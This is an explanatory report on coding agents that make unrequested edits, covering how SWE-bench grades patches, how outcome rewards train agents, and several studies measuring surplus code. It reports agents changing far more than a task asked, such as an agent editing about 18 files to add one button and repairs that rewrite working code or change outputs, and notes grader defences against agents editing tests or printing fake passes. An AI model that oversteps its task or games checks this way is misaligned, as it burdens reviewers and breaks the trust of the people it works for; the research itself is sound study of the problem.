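# Unrequested edits and leftover scratch files from coding agents

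## How a coding agent's patch is produced, tested and rewarded

Coding agents are AI systems that read, edit and run a software project's code with little supervision. Users often complain that these agents change more than the task called for. One customer of Cursor, which sells a code editor and coding agents, asked an agent to add a button that copies text to the clipboard, a job for one or two files. According to the customer's forum post, *Linear @Cursor cloud agent (Sonnet 4.5) makes overly broad edits*, the agent changed about 18 files, reformatting code, removing comments and fixing unrelated type errors as well as adding the button.

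Cursor replied that this was expected behavior. The company sets up its cloud agents to finish a task without follow-up questions, run the project's checks and get everything into a working state, which makes them more likely to tidy up nearby code. The customer had noticed that the same model stayed much closer to the request in Cursor's editor, where a person watches and steers it. So at least some of the extra edits come from the software and instructions around the model. Some may also come from how developers grade and train the model, depending on what the grading checks.

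### Patches, pull requests and code review

A repository contains a software project's files and the history of every change to them. Programmers usually send each other changes as a patch, or diff, which lists the lines to remove from and add to each file, relative to a known state of the repository. Changing one word in a line appears as one line removed and one line added, and a new file appears as a block of added lines. A scratch script that the author forgot to delete can therefore end up in the patch alongside the fix.

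On GitHub, which hosts much open-source software, a contributor proposes a patch by opening a pull request. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes a pull request as the proposed changes with a discussion and a merge button. It lets outsiders contribute and leaves a record of who proposed a change, who approved it and why. Code review also happens in the pull request. A maintainer, someone allowed to change the project's official copy, reads the diff, comments on it, and either accepts the patch or asks for changes. The contributor keeps revising the patch until the maintainer merges or rejects it.

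Maintainers look at more than whether the code works. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hired four maintainers of well-known Python projects to review patches by agents. It gave them three reasons to choose from when rejecting a patch: it does not solve the problem, it breaks other code, or its quality is poor, which covers verbose code and code that ignores the project's standards. Such judgments are noisy, as the maintainers accepted only about 68% of the 47 unlabeled patches that METR included from human developers, all of which the projects had already merged.

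Reviewers also have to spend time reading an extra edit, even if it is harmless or an improvement, and they have much more to review than they used to. Treude and Baltes note that GitHub reported agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. They also cite Faros AI, a vendor of developer analytics, which compared each organization's period of heaviest AI use with its period of lightest use and found the median time in review up by 441.5%. Other things may also have changed between the two periods. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about working with agents, asks that an agent's pull request be small enough to review efficiently, and prefers several small ones to one big one.

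### An agent's run

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and a working copy of the repository. The model cannot open a file by itself, so it writes a command. The harness runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, documents a minimal setup in which the model works through a single command-line tool. The model explores the project, edits source files, and then submits its work by printing a fixed marker followed by its diff.

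Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, give a small invented example of what happens in between. An issue, which is the written report of a bug or a request, complains that a function called parse_date raises an error on an empty piece of text, when it should return None, Python's value for "nothing". The agent's run goes like this:

1. It explores the repository to find the function.
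2. It reproduces the bug with a short script that triggers the error.
3. It probes for the cause, and on the way adds a type check and a line that logs debugging output.
4. It writes the fix.
5. In a last pass over its work it renames a variable.
6. It deletes the reproduction script and submits.

The submitted patch has four separate blocks of changed lines: the type check, the log line, the fix and the new variable name. Only the fix matters to the bug. The script isn't in the patch because the agent deleted it, and a diff compares only the first and last states of the repository. If the agent had not deleted it, the patch could have included the script as well. Real runs are messier, with the agent running tests, finding that the fix fails and going back. Goel and colleagues found that debugging leftovers such as the log line are rare in patches that pass their tests. Surplus code in those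 patches looks more like the renamed variable.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the research on coding agents relies on SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, or on one of its later versions. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions that cover Java and other languages, include images, or have longer tasks. The original has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. According to SWE-bench's overview, each task comes from a real pull request that was linked to an issue and changed at least one test file.

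The benchmark's builders ran the project's tests before and after applying the developer patch, the change that the project itself merged. Tests that failed before and passed after became the fail-to-pass tests, which are used to check that the bug is fixed. Tests that passed both times became the pass-to-pass tests, which are used to check that nothing else broke. The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, but not these tests.

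The agent returns just a patch. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* specifies a record containing the task name, the model name, and the patch as a string of text. The grader starts a container, a sealed-off environment with the project already installed, and applies the patch there. It resets the test files so that, as Goel and colleagues point out, an agent cannot alter its result by editing the tests. Then it runs the tests and reads the log.

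A task counts as resolved only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests succeed. The grading code, published in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, has a label for partial success but does not count it as resolved. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that the official protocol gives a partial fix the same score as a fix that breaks something else, or no valid patch at all. After the run, a clean-up function stops and removes the container, along with any stray files inside.

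The code also has some protection against false passes. A patch could print its own "PASSED" lines into the log, so the grader compares the log with the exit status of the test command. It also counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure. The grader does not take the size of the patch into account.

In the parse_date example, the task's test calls the function on empty text and checks that the result is None. The test passes with all four blocks or with the fix alone, so both patches get the same grade. More generally, an edit affects the grade only if it changes the outcome of one of the listed tests. An extra edit that breaks well-tested behavior will make the agent fail the task. Reformatting, a deleted comment, a summary document in the top folder, or new behavior on inputs that no test tries will normally not affect the grade.

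In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu generated further tests for patches that had already passed the benchmark's tests. On average, 29.6% of those patches behaved differently from the developer's patch. Some may still be correct, since two correct fixes can behave differently in a case the issue didn't mention. Because passing the tests doesn't prove that a patch is correct, program repair researchers call such a patch "plausible" instead.

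### SWE-bench Verified in late 2026

Most studies of agents' surplus edits use SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in August 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks for vague issue texts and unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 5% to 10% of those 500 are still flawed.

OpenAI itself has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. In February 2026, its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had serious faults in the tests or the description. Those tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini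 3 Flash could each reproduce developer patches or the exact wording of issues for some tasks. OpenAI recommended that other developers move to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that one as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

Both faults affect the study of surplus edits. In 18.8% of the audited Verified tasks, the tests check for things the description never mentions. One task comes from a pull request that fixed three problems in one mathematical function, but the description given to the model covers only one of them. Models often made exactly the fix described and failed, so tasks like this penalize sticking to the request. Contamination probably distorts results in the other direction, by making models look more restrained than they would on a fresh problem,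 because a model that remembers the developer patch can reproduce a compact fix it might not have come up with itself.

Researchers still use Verified, partly because it includes a developer patch for every task. Goel and colleagues ran 18 models on it in 2026 and got resolve rates from 64.0% to 89.4%, though they warned that the benchmark may be contaminated. They were studying the content of the patches that passed, and unfair tests distort that kind of study less than they distort a ranking of models by score.

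### From grade to reward

Developers can use the same setup to train a model as well as grade it. They combine several training methods, which differ in what the model learns from.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from examples that pair an input with the output the developer wants. Training adjusts the model to make that output more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model learns both good and bad habits from the examples. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) used SFT in *Refine After Generation* to build a small model that shortens other models' patches, with a bulky patch as the input and a concise one as the target.

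Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This change is measured against a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, which discourages the model from drifting too far from that copy. After their SFT stage, Luo and colleagues used 822 such pairs, in which the chosen answer was the developer patch and the rejected one was a larger patch written by their own model.

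Reinforcement learning can train an agent without a reference solution, as long as there is a way to score its attempts. The simplest score for code is an outcome reward, which is computed from the end result alone. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, the documentation for a training system, describes the usual setup. The agent works in a sandbox until it submits or runs out of turns or time. The system then applies the patch in a fresh container, runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and sends the result to the trainer with the record of the run. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.

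*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train a model on such rewards. The model attempts the same task several times. The trainer scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training then makes attempts with adjusted scores above zero more likely and those with scores below zero less likely.

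If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt scores about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

In the basic method, a single reward applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces the step that renamed a variable as strongly as the step that fixed the bug. Two passing attempts also get the same score, even if one changed three lines and the other fifty. It is less clear whether this explains why agents over-edit, because a reward that ignores size does not appear to favor larger patches.

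## Large, unneeded, unrequested and unwanted changes told apart

The complaint from the Cursor customer who asked for a clipboard button combined four problems. The patch was large, at about 18 files. Most of the edits were unneeded, because the button would have worked without them. The request didn't mention formatting or type errors, so the edits to those were unrequested. The customer, who had to review the patch, also didn't want them. Many other patches have only some of these problems, and researchers who measure one sometimes report the result as though they had measured another.

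Stated exactly, the four notions are:

- A patch is *large* if it changes more than a reference patch for the same task, usually the developer patch.
- A change is *unneeded* if someone can revert it and a chosen check, usually the task tests, still passes.
- A change is *unrequested* if the task neither asked for it nor implied it, whether or not it does any harm.
- A change is *unwanted* if the reviewer responsible for the code would ask the contributor to remove it.

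Anyone can check whether a change is large by counting lines, and whether it is unneeded by running tests. Deciding whether it is unrequested takes judgment about what the task implies, and whether it is unwanted depends on a particular person.

### Size compared with the developer patch

Luo and colleagues compared patch sizes across 28 systems from the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, using only patches that passed the task tests. For each patch, they divided the total number of lines added and deleted by the same total for the developers' patch. They then averaged these ratios over all the tasks a system had solved and subtracted 100%, so zero means the same size as the developers' patches.

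The median system's patches were 121.78% larger than the developers', or a little over twice the size. It touched 13.06% more files and added 43.99% more cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through code and rises with every new branch, so the extra lines were not all comments and blank space. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. In Luo and colleagues' table, three systems (Agentless, AutoCodeRover and SWE-Rizzo) fall below the developers on files touched, complexity, and lines added minus lines deleted, although they write as if all 28 were higher on those measures too.

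An average of ratios can make the excess look bigger than it is. Suppose a developer fixes one bug by changing 2 lines and another by changing 50, and an agent changes 12 and 50 lines for the same bugs. The agent's excess is 500% on the first task and zero on the second. The average is 250%, although the agent changed only 19% more lines in total. The four systems above +1,000% were also the ones that most often left test files or reproduction scripts in their patches.

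The software around the model seems to affect the size of changes a lot. Five of the systems ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, but their excess ranged from 82% in Lingxi to 691% in SWE-agent, a widely used open-source harness. They didn't all solve the same tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

These comparisons also count the tests that agents write but not the tests that developers write. SWE-bench splits each original pull request into a patch of source changes and a patch of test changes, and the "developer patch" is only the first. A developer who writes ten lines of fix and thirty lines of tests counts as changing ten lines, while an agent that does the same counts as changing forty.

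Goel and colleagues studied 18 newer models running in GitHub Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' source patches, much like the earlier systems. Excluding test files lowered the ratio to 1.09. Also excluding documentation, comments and formatting lowered it to 0.86, so the median model changed fewer lines of code than the developers had. Luo and colleagues also compared against the benchmark's developer patches, so their figures are probably distorted in the same way.

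Human developers' work looks just as bloated if one counts every changed line. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), in which people labeled the changed lines in developers' bug fixes one by one, reports that only an estimated 22% to 38% of the lines helped to fix the bug. Much of the rest was tests and documentation, and only half of the changes were in production code, the code that users run.

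The comparison also depends on the benchmark. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, looked at 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved across five benchmarks. Its patches were typically larger than the reference patch on FeatBench, where the tasks change existing functions and give no hints about the implementation. They were typically smaller on FeatureBench, where the agent has to restore code removed from a project. On the other three, including SWE-bench Verified, they were about the same size. Comments and built-in documentation make up 33.8% of the reference lines on FeatureBench, and an agent can usually pass the tests without restoring them. Shayanfar and colleagues conclude that a reference patch is a point of comparison and doesn't set the correct size.

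### Reverting one block at a time

A patch the same size as the developer's could still be half unneeded changes. To find such changes, Goel and colleagues collected 7,660 patches that had passed their tests, 6,728 of them from SWE-bench Verified, and split each into blocks. A block is a run of neighboring changed lines, or a whole file if the agent created or deleted it. They reverted one block at a time, leaving the rest of the patch in place, and reran the task tests. They counted the block as needed if the tests failed and as unneeded if the tests still passed.

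The share of needed blocks is the patch's necessity precision, or NP:

NP = (1 / |U|) × Σ n(u), where n(u) = 1 − O(S ⊖ u)

U is the set of blocks in the patch, and |U| is the number of blocks. S is the finished code, and S ⊖ u is that code with block u reverted. O is the check, which gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. So n(u) is 1 if the code fails without block u, and 0 if it passes.

For the four-block parse_date patch, the task's test fails only when someone reverts the fix, so NP = (0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1/4.

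An NP of 1 means that no single block can be removed without the patch failing the check. Such a patch is called 1-minimal, and checking for this takes only one test run per block. There are two stricter notions of minimality. A globally minimal patch has the fewest blocks of any patch that would pass the check, including patches nobody has written. Finding it means searching through combinations of edits, which isn't feasible for a whole repository. A semantically minimal patch makes the smallest change in the program's behavior that satisfies a specification. This is probably closest to what a reviewer has in mind, but few projects have a precise enough specification, and using the tests as the specification brings back all their gaps.

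*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that falls between 1-minimal and globally minimal. The minimal patch is the shortest one that still works and can be made by deleting parts of the agent's patch. The surplus is how much longer the agent's patch is than the minimal one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel with 21 changed lines in five blocks. Only three of those lines were needed, and they matched the human fix.

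There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to keep or drop five blocks, but more than a million for twenty. Mathai and colleagues therefore approximate the shortest patch by trying to remove large groups first: everything the agent wrote between two test runs, then everything in one file, then single edits. They can repeat each stage until they find nothing more to remove, because some edits become removable only after others are gone. For instance, a helper function can't be removed while another line still calls it.

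On Linux kernel fixes by four different agents, this removed 17.9% to 32.9% of the patches' length, excluding single-edit patches. The only check during removal was a script that triggers the original crash, so some of the deleted code may have been useful in ways the script didn't test. There can't have been much of it, though, because the share of patches that stopped the crash and that an AI judge considered equivalent to the developers' fix fell by about one percentage point at most.

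### How much code the tests did not need

Agents write slightly leaner code than developers on SWE-bench Verified, by Goel and colleagues' measure. The average NP for code blocks was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers on the same tasks. Of the 18 models, eleven did significantly better than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three (Google's Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash) did significantly worse.

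Both averages are inflated by patches with a single code block, which automatically score 1 because removing the only block brings back the original bug. Half of the developer patches and 62% of those by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 have only one block. Among patches with two or more code blocks, developers average 0.729 and agents about 0.75. The agents keep their small lead, but roughly a quarter of the code blocks in these patches are unneeded in both groups.

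These figures cover only code, because SWE-bench's grader resets the test files and so can't be used to check whether a test edit is needed. If test edits and all other changes are included, the agents' average falls to 0.472, but the score then reflects how many tests a model writes more than how tidy its code is. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 0.273 on this measure, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely adds tests, scores 0.848.

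Goel and colleagues also graded 932 patches from DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark (unrelated to a 2025 coding model of the same name) with 113 long tasks in five programming languages. The tasks are to add new features, and the patches have about six times as many blocks. In the table below, "extra edits" means unneeded blocks plus any test edits the grader can't judge.

| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE benchmark |
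|---|---|---|
| Average NP for code, agents | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| Average NP for code, developers | 0.864 | 0.785 |
| Share of extra edits that are code | 21% | 58% |
| Share of extra edits that are tests | 61% | 26% |
| Share of extra edits that are documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Rank correlation between a model's NP for code and its resolve rate | −0.10 | −0.59 |

Most of what agents add beyond what the task needs is tests and documentation on short bug fixes, but code on longer feature work, where they still add about as much surplus as the developers do. Longer tasks are probably closer to what people now use agents for, so the low share of surplus code on SWE-bench Verified may not hold in everyday work.

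### Differences between models

Models that solve about the same number of tasks can differ a lot in how much unneeded code they write. In the study by Goel and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4%, but Sonnet left an average of 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

Size doesn't show all of these differences either. Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both changed about 0.85 lines of code for every line the developers changed, but Sonnet's NP was 0.922 and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 0.887. Goel and colleagues compared the two measures directly by testing how well each identified code blocks outside every function the developer had touched, which they assumed the developer probably wouldn't have written. Given one such block and one other block, the unneeded label identified the right one about 72% of the time, counting ties as half,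 while block size did no better than chance. Still, most of the blocks labeled unneeded were inside functions that the developer had also changed.

It isn't clear whether more capable models over-edit more. On SWE-bench Verified, resolve rate and NP are nearly unrelated. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49.6% of the tasks with an NP of 0.866, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68.1% with an NP of 0.730. This may be because stronger models solve harder tasks, which need more complicated patches, but the correlation was still −0.52 when Goel and colleagues compared each model with the others on the same tasks. There are exceptions, such as Kimi K3, which solved 66.4% with an NP of 0.822.

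Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern for size. Patches from the 12 highest-ranked systems in their survey were on average 223% larger than the developers' patches, and those from the 12 lowest-ranked were 118% larger. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between patches.

The harness made little difference to NP. Goel and colleagues ran three of their models in both Copilot CLI and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and no model's NP on SWE-bench Verified differed by more than 0.016 between the two. This result and the wide range of sizes for Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that the harness mostly affects how many tests, scripts and documents end up in a patch, and that surplus code within the fix comes more from the model. The result doesn't refute Cursor's explanation for the clipboard patch, because nobody steers an agent during a benchmark.

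### What the developers would have done

Unrequested changes are hard to count because a task description doesn't list everything it leaves out. One solution is to specify beforehand which parts of the repository each task should change and which are off limits. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) does this in a small pilot and counts the edits outside the parts that should change. This comes close to the definition of an unrequested change, but someone has to prepare every task by hand, and the count misses any extra changes the agent makes inside a file it was supposed to edit.

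Goel and colleagues instead used the developer's version as a stand-in for the request. They took the code blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts, called behavioral probes, to find out what each block did. They gave the model the issue and the block, but neither the task tests nor the developer patch. Each probe called the changed code with various inputs and printed the results. They ran each probe on the project with the agent's full patch, with that patch minus the block, and with the developer patch.

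If the first two versions print the same thing, the block has no visible effect. If they differ, the third shows which of them the developer's version resembles. As a control, the researchers also probed 112 blocks that the tests did need, and the probes detected an effect from every one. These are the results for the 3,559 unneeded blocks that they could probe:

| Behavior of the developer's version | Blocks | Share |
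|---|---|---|
| Same as the agent's full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Same as the agent's patch without the block | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | 133 | 3.7% |
| Different from both | 169 | 4.7% |
| No probe found any effect from the block | 408 | 11.5% |

In the first row, the agent and the developer made the same change to the program's behavior, but the tests didn't cover it. More than a third of the "unneeded" blocks are like this, so Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper limit on the real excess. In the second row, the agent changed something the developer had left alone, which Goel and colleagues call an unrequested change. The blocks in the last row have no effect, such as a check for something that can't happen. This last figure is the least certain, because a second AI judge, given a sample of the same blocks, found no effect about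 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the first judge.

Of the roughly 15,200 code blocks the agents wrote, about one in ten changed behavior that the developer hadn't changed, and fewer than one in thirty had no effect. The typical surplus block therefore has an effect that a reviewer has to work out.

### A lead that turns into a deficit

Goel and colleagues then graded all the code again with a stricter check, which counts a block as needed if the tests fail without it or if it changes the program's behavior in the same way as the developer patch. The agents' average NP rises from 0.887 to 0.925 and the developers' from 0.864 to 0.970, so the agents go from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Twelve of the 18 models fall significantly below the developers, and none is above them. Among patches with at least two code blocks, the agents are 11 points behind.

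Part of the reversal is built into the stricter check, so it doesn't by itself show that agents over-edit and that the tests had hidden it. Any developer block that changes behavior automatically counts as needed, even if the issue never asked for it, because its effect matches the developer patch it belongs to. An agent's block has to match a patch that someone else wrote. Of the 432 developer blocks the researchers probed, 363 had any effect, and all 363 automatically counted as needed.

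A third way of counting applies the same rule to agents and developers, accepting any block that has a visible effect. The agents again score slightly higher, at 0.978 against the developers' 0.970. But this rule is too lenient to test for over-editing, because any surplus feature that works would pass.

The three results fit together if both agents and developers write code that goes beyond what the tests require. Agents don't write more of this extra code than developers, and very little of it is padding. But agents fairly often make changes to behavior that the developer of the same fix chose not to make. That supports a narrower claim than "agents over-edit", and how serious these changes are depends on how good a guide the developer's choice is.

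The developer's own change isn't always a good guide to what was requested. In one task from OpenAI's audit, the description covered only one of the developer's three fixes, so an agent that made all three would match the developer but go beyond the request.

An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, points to the same tendency in older agents. Wang, Pradel and Liu closely examined 77 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but behaved differently from the developer patch. The difference came from something extra the agent had done in 21 patches (27.3%) and from something it had left out in only four (5.2%). Most of the rest made the same change in a different way.

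Some of the extra changes did damage. In one patch for Django, a web framework, the agent fixed the bug but also repeated an unrelated line, which put duplicate entries into a list. Of the 22 patches the researchers judged definitely wrong, eight were wrong because of an extra change. For 51 of the 77, they couldn't tell whether the patch was right because the issue didn't include enough detail. In one of these, about saving figures in the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent's fix left a reloaded figure without its canvas, the object that draws it, while the developer's fix kept the canvas available. The issue didn't specify which behavior was right. Since the researchers couldn't decide two-thirds of these cases even with the developer's patch to compare, an agent with only the issue text will often have to guess what the task implies.

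### Who can say that a change is unwanted

The person who has to maintain the code decides whether the agent guessed well. The study by Goel and colleagues has no human labels yet. The researchers have chosen 80 code blocks for people to mark as required, over-editing or unsure, but so far only two AI models have labeled them. The two models agreed on 72 of the 80, and both are among the models whose patches the study grades. The researchers will do the human labeling themselves. Their labels will show whether a careful reader agrees with the tests, but a project's maintainers could still judge the edits differently.

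Maintainers may have good reasons to want code that no test needs. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case from CronTab, a program for handling scheduled jobs. The task was to make it work with Python 3, which had dropped some names that Python 2 had. The developer defined replacements once, for the whole file. The agent rewrote only the places the task exercised, inside a single function. Both changes passed the tests for that task and for the next one.

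Later the agent had to add support for weekday ranges that end on a Sunday. It succeeded when it started from the developer's version, but failed 8 of the 10 tests when it started from its own earlier version, because other parts of the file still used the missing names. The agent's narrower edit did what the first task's tests needed, but it left out changes that a maintainer thinking about the next task would have wanted.

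### Four awkward cases

The type check in the parse_date example guards against an input that no test tries. It adds a line or two, so it hardly affects the patch's size, and the tests don't need it. A probe that passes a number instead of text might get a different error with the guard than without it. If the developer's fix treats numbers the same way as the guard, the stricter check counts the guard as needed. Otherwise, it counts the guard as unrequested. If an earlier line already rejects numbers, the guard is inert. Even then, one maintainer might welcome the protection, while another might object that it hides a mistake in the calling code. Guards like this are common. Of the 77 patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu examined, 13 behaved differently because they explicitly handled extra situations.

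An added regression test, which checks that the bug doesn't come back, can easily double the size of a small patch. It also nearly always counts as unneeded, because deleting one test rarely makes another fail. In the data of Goel and colleagues, 99.8% of the test blocks on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded, as were 84.5% on DeepSWE, even though its grader doesn't reset test files. The test is seldom requested in the issue text, but every SWE-bench task comes from a pull request in which the developers changed tests, so arguably these projects expect one. Many reviewers would welcome the test, so a count that treats it as excess is a poor measure of over-editing.

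By contrast, renaming a local variable is a tiny change that nobody requested and that has no effect on behavior, but a reviewer still has to check that the agent changed the name everywhere. Block-by-block reverting can also wrongly count the rename as needed. Suppose the agent renames the variable in two blocks, one that sets its value and one that uses it. Reverting either block alone leaves two names for one variable, so the program crashes and both blocks count as needed, even though reverting them together would do no harm. The method of Mathai and colleagues can avoid this mistake if the agent made the change with a single search-and-replace command, because the method then treats the whole rename as one edit.

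A patch can also contain two blocks of which it needs only one. Suppose an agent makes parse_date return None at the start of the function when the text is empty, and also adds code further down that catches the error and returns None. Either block fixes the bug on its own, so reverting them one at a time makes both look unneeded and gives an NP of 0, although reverting both brings the bug back. Goel and colleagues tested how often this happens by removing every block that their stricter check had marked as unneeded, all at once. Of 6,724 patches, 6,710 still passed, so pairs like this are rare in practice.

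## Extra changes to source code: validation, rewrites, refactoring, formatting and dependencies

Unneeded code might reject bad input, rewrite a calculation that already worked, or save the output in a new format. These kinds are easier to tell apart on a bug whose smallest repair is known, because everything beyond that repair is extra.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, made 400 such bugs. They took short Python functions, averaging about ten lines of code, from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. They damaged each function in one or two places, for instance by changing < to <= or True to False, and kept it only if it then failed its tests. The smallest repair is to undo the damage, which never touches more than two lines. The models received the task description and the damaged function, and had to reply with a repaired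 function. They ran without an agent harness.

### A 60-line answer to a one-line bug

One of the functions had an off-by-one error. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that correcting a single line makes it pass all five of its tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also produced a version that passed all five, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve.

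The researchers then gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median patch inserted between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model.

### Two measures of excess

To measure excess across all 400 functions, Zhu and colleagues count tokens, which here are the names, keywords, operators and punctuation marks of the Python code. The Levenshtein distance between two pieces of code is the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer piece gives a distance d between 0 and 1. If C is the damaged function, G the known repair and M the model's repair, then:

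excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a function has 100 tokens, one of them wrong. The known repair has a distance of 1/100 = 0.01. A model that corrects the token and adds 60 more has a distance of 61/160 = 0.38, so its excess is 0.37. The researchers remove comments and formatting before measuring distance, so reformatting the whole function doesn't raise a model's score.

A short addition can make code much harder to follow, so they also measure added cognitive complexity. This score rises with every branch and loop, and rises faster when these are nested. The added complexity is the score of the model's repair minus that of the known repair. Both measures cover only repairs that pass the tests.

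The average excess across all the models was 0.195. The table shows some of the results, with the result for less reasoning before the slash and the result for more reasoning after it.

| Model | Functions repaired | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% / 91.2% | 0.070 / 0.075 | 0.08 / 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8% / 89.8% | 0.101 / 0.094 | 0.25 / 0.13 |
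| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% / 85.8% | 0.129 / 0.145 | 0.36 / 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% / 76.3% | 0.275 / 0.265 | 1.22 / 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% / 82.3% | 0.299 / 0.299 | 0.79 / 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% / 72.3% | 0.327 / 0.395 | 1.56 / 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | 73.8% / 71.3% | 0.397 / 0.438 | 2.88 / 3.83 |

Claude Opus 4.7 repaired the most functions of any model in the table and made the smallest edits, so a model doesn't need a large rewrite to fix a bug.

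A high score doesn't always mean over-editing. One annotator examined 100 high-excess repairs without knowing which model had written them, and found unnecessary edits in 79. The annotator judged another 17 to be reasonable alternative fixes and four to be unclear. The request ended with "Fix and complete my function," which may also have encouraged additions. Adding a clause about keeping the original code reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it.

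### Five kinds of excess

Zhu and colleagues also made a larger set of 2,000 damaged functions from the same problems and gave it to five models, which produced 8,195 passing repairs. They had GPT-5.5 define the kinds of over-editing and label the 530 repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair can have several labels. They later labeled the other passing repairs and reported the results for five ranges of excess. The last column here can be calculated from those results.

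| Kind | What the model does | Share of the 530 largest | Share of all passing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | Adds broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | about 25% |
| Data-flow rewrite | Solves the task again in another way | 63.2% | about 14% |
| Contract drift | Changes outputs or side effects | 34.7% | about 19% |
| Feature accretion | Adds plotting or reporting extras | 23.6% | about 12% |
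| Dependency fallback | Adds backup resources or built-in data | 3.2% | under 1% |

Slightly more than half of the passing repairs had none of these problems. Among the rest, wholesale rewrites occurred mostly in the largest edits, while extra checks and changed outputs were also common in medium-sized ones.

In one case of defensive generalization, a function wrongly rejected numeric strings, and the fix required correcting one check. GPT-5.5 also added JSON parsing, separate handling for strings, lists and single values, checks for infinite numbers, and new labels on a plot.

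A data-flow rewrite replaces working code. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 had to fix the check for empty input in a function that counts fruit. The counting code was short and correct, but the model replaced it with its own dictionaries and loops.

In contract drift, a function no longer gives other programs what they expect from it. In one case, GPT-5.5 was repairing a function that records processor use. The original function wrote one record per line, but GPT-5.5's version collects the measurements and writes them as a single JSON array. The tests still pass, but a program that reads the file line by line could stop working.

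Feature accretion means adding features the user didn't request. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 needed to correct the number of samples and an index in a plotting function, but it also added scatter points, a theoretical curve, lines for the mean and standard deviation, a legend and a grid.

A dependency fallback is code added in case a resource is missing, and it doesn't have to add a dependency. For example, while fixing a function that counts words and ignores common ones such as "the", GPT-5.5 added its own list of common words as a backup. It also changed how the function removes duplicates.

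The share for defensive generalization depends a lot on GPT-5.5, which wrote 213 of the 530 largest repairs. About 81% of its repairs had this label, compared with 53% for the other four models, whose most common problem was rewriting the data flow. GPT-5.5 also assigned the labels, so it labeled many of its own repairs. Five models that independently labeled a sample mostly agreed, but their agreement on contract drift was only moderate.

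Defensive code also appears in whole repositories. Goel and colleagues found unneeded blocks there that either raise an error on some nearby input or suppress one.

### Bugs and models that produce the most excess

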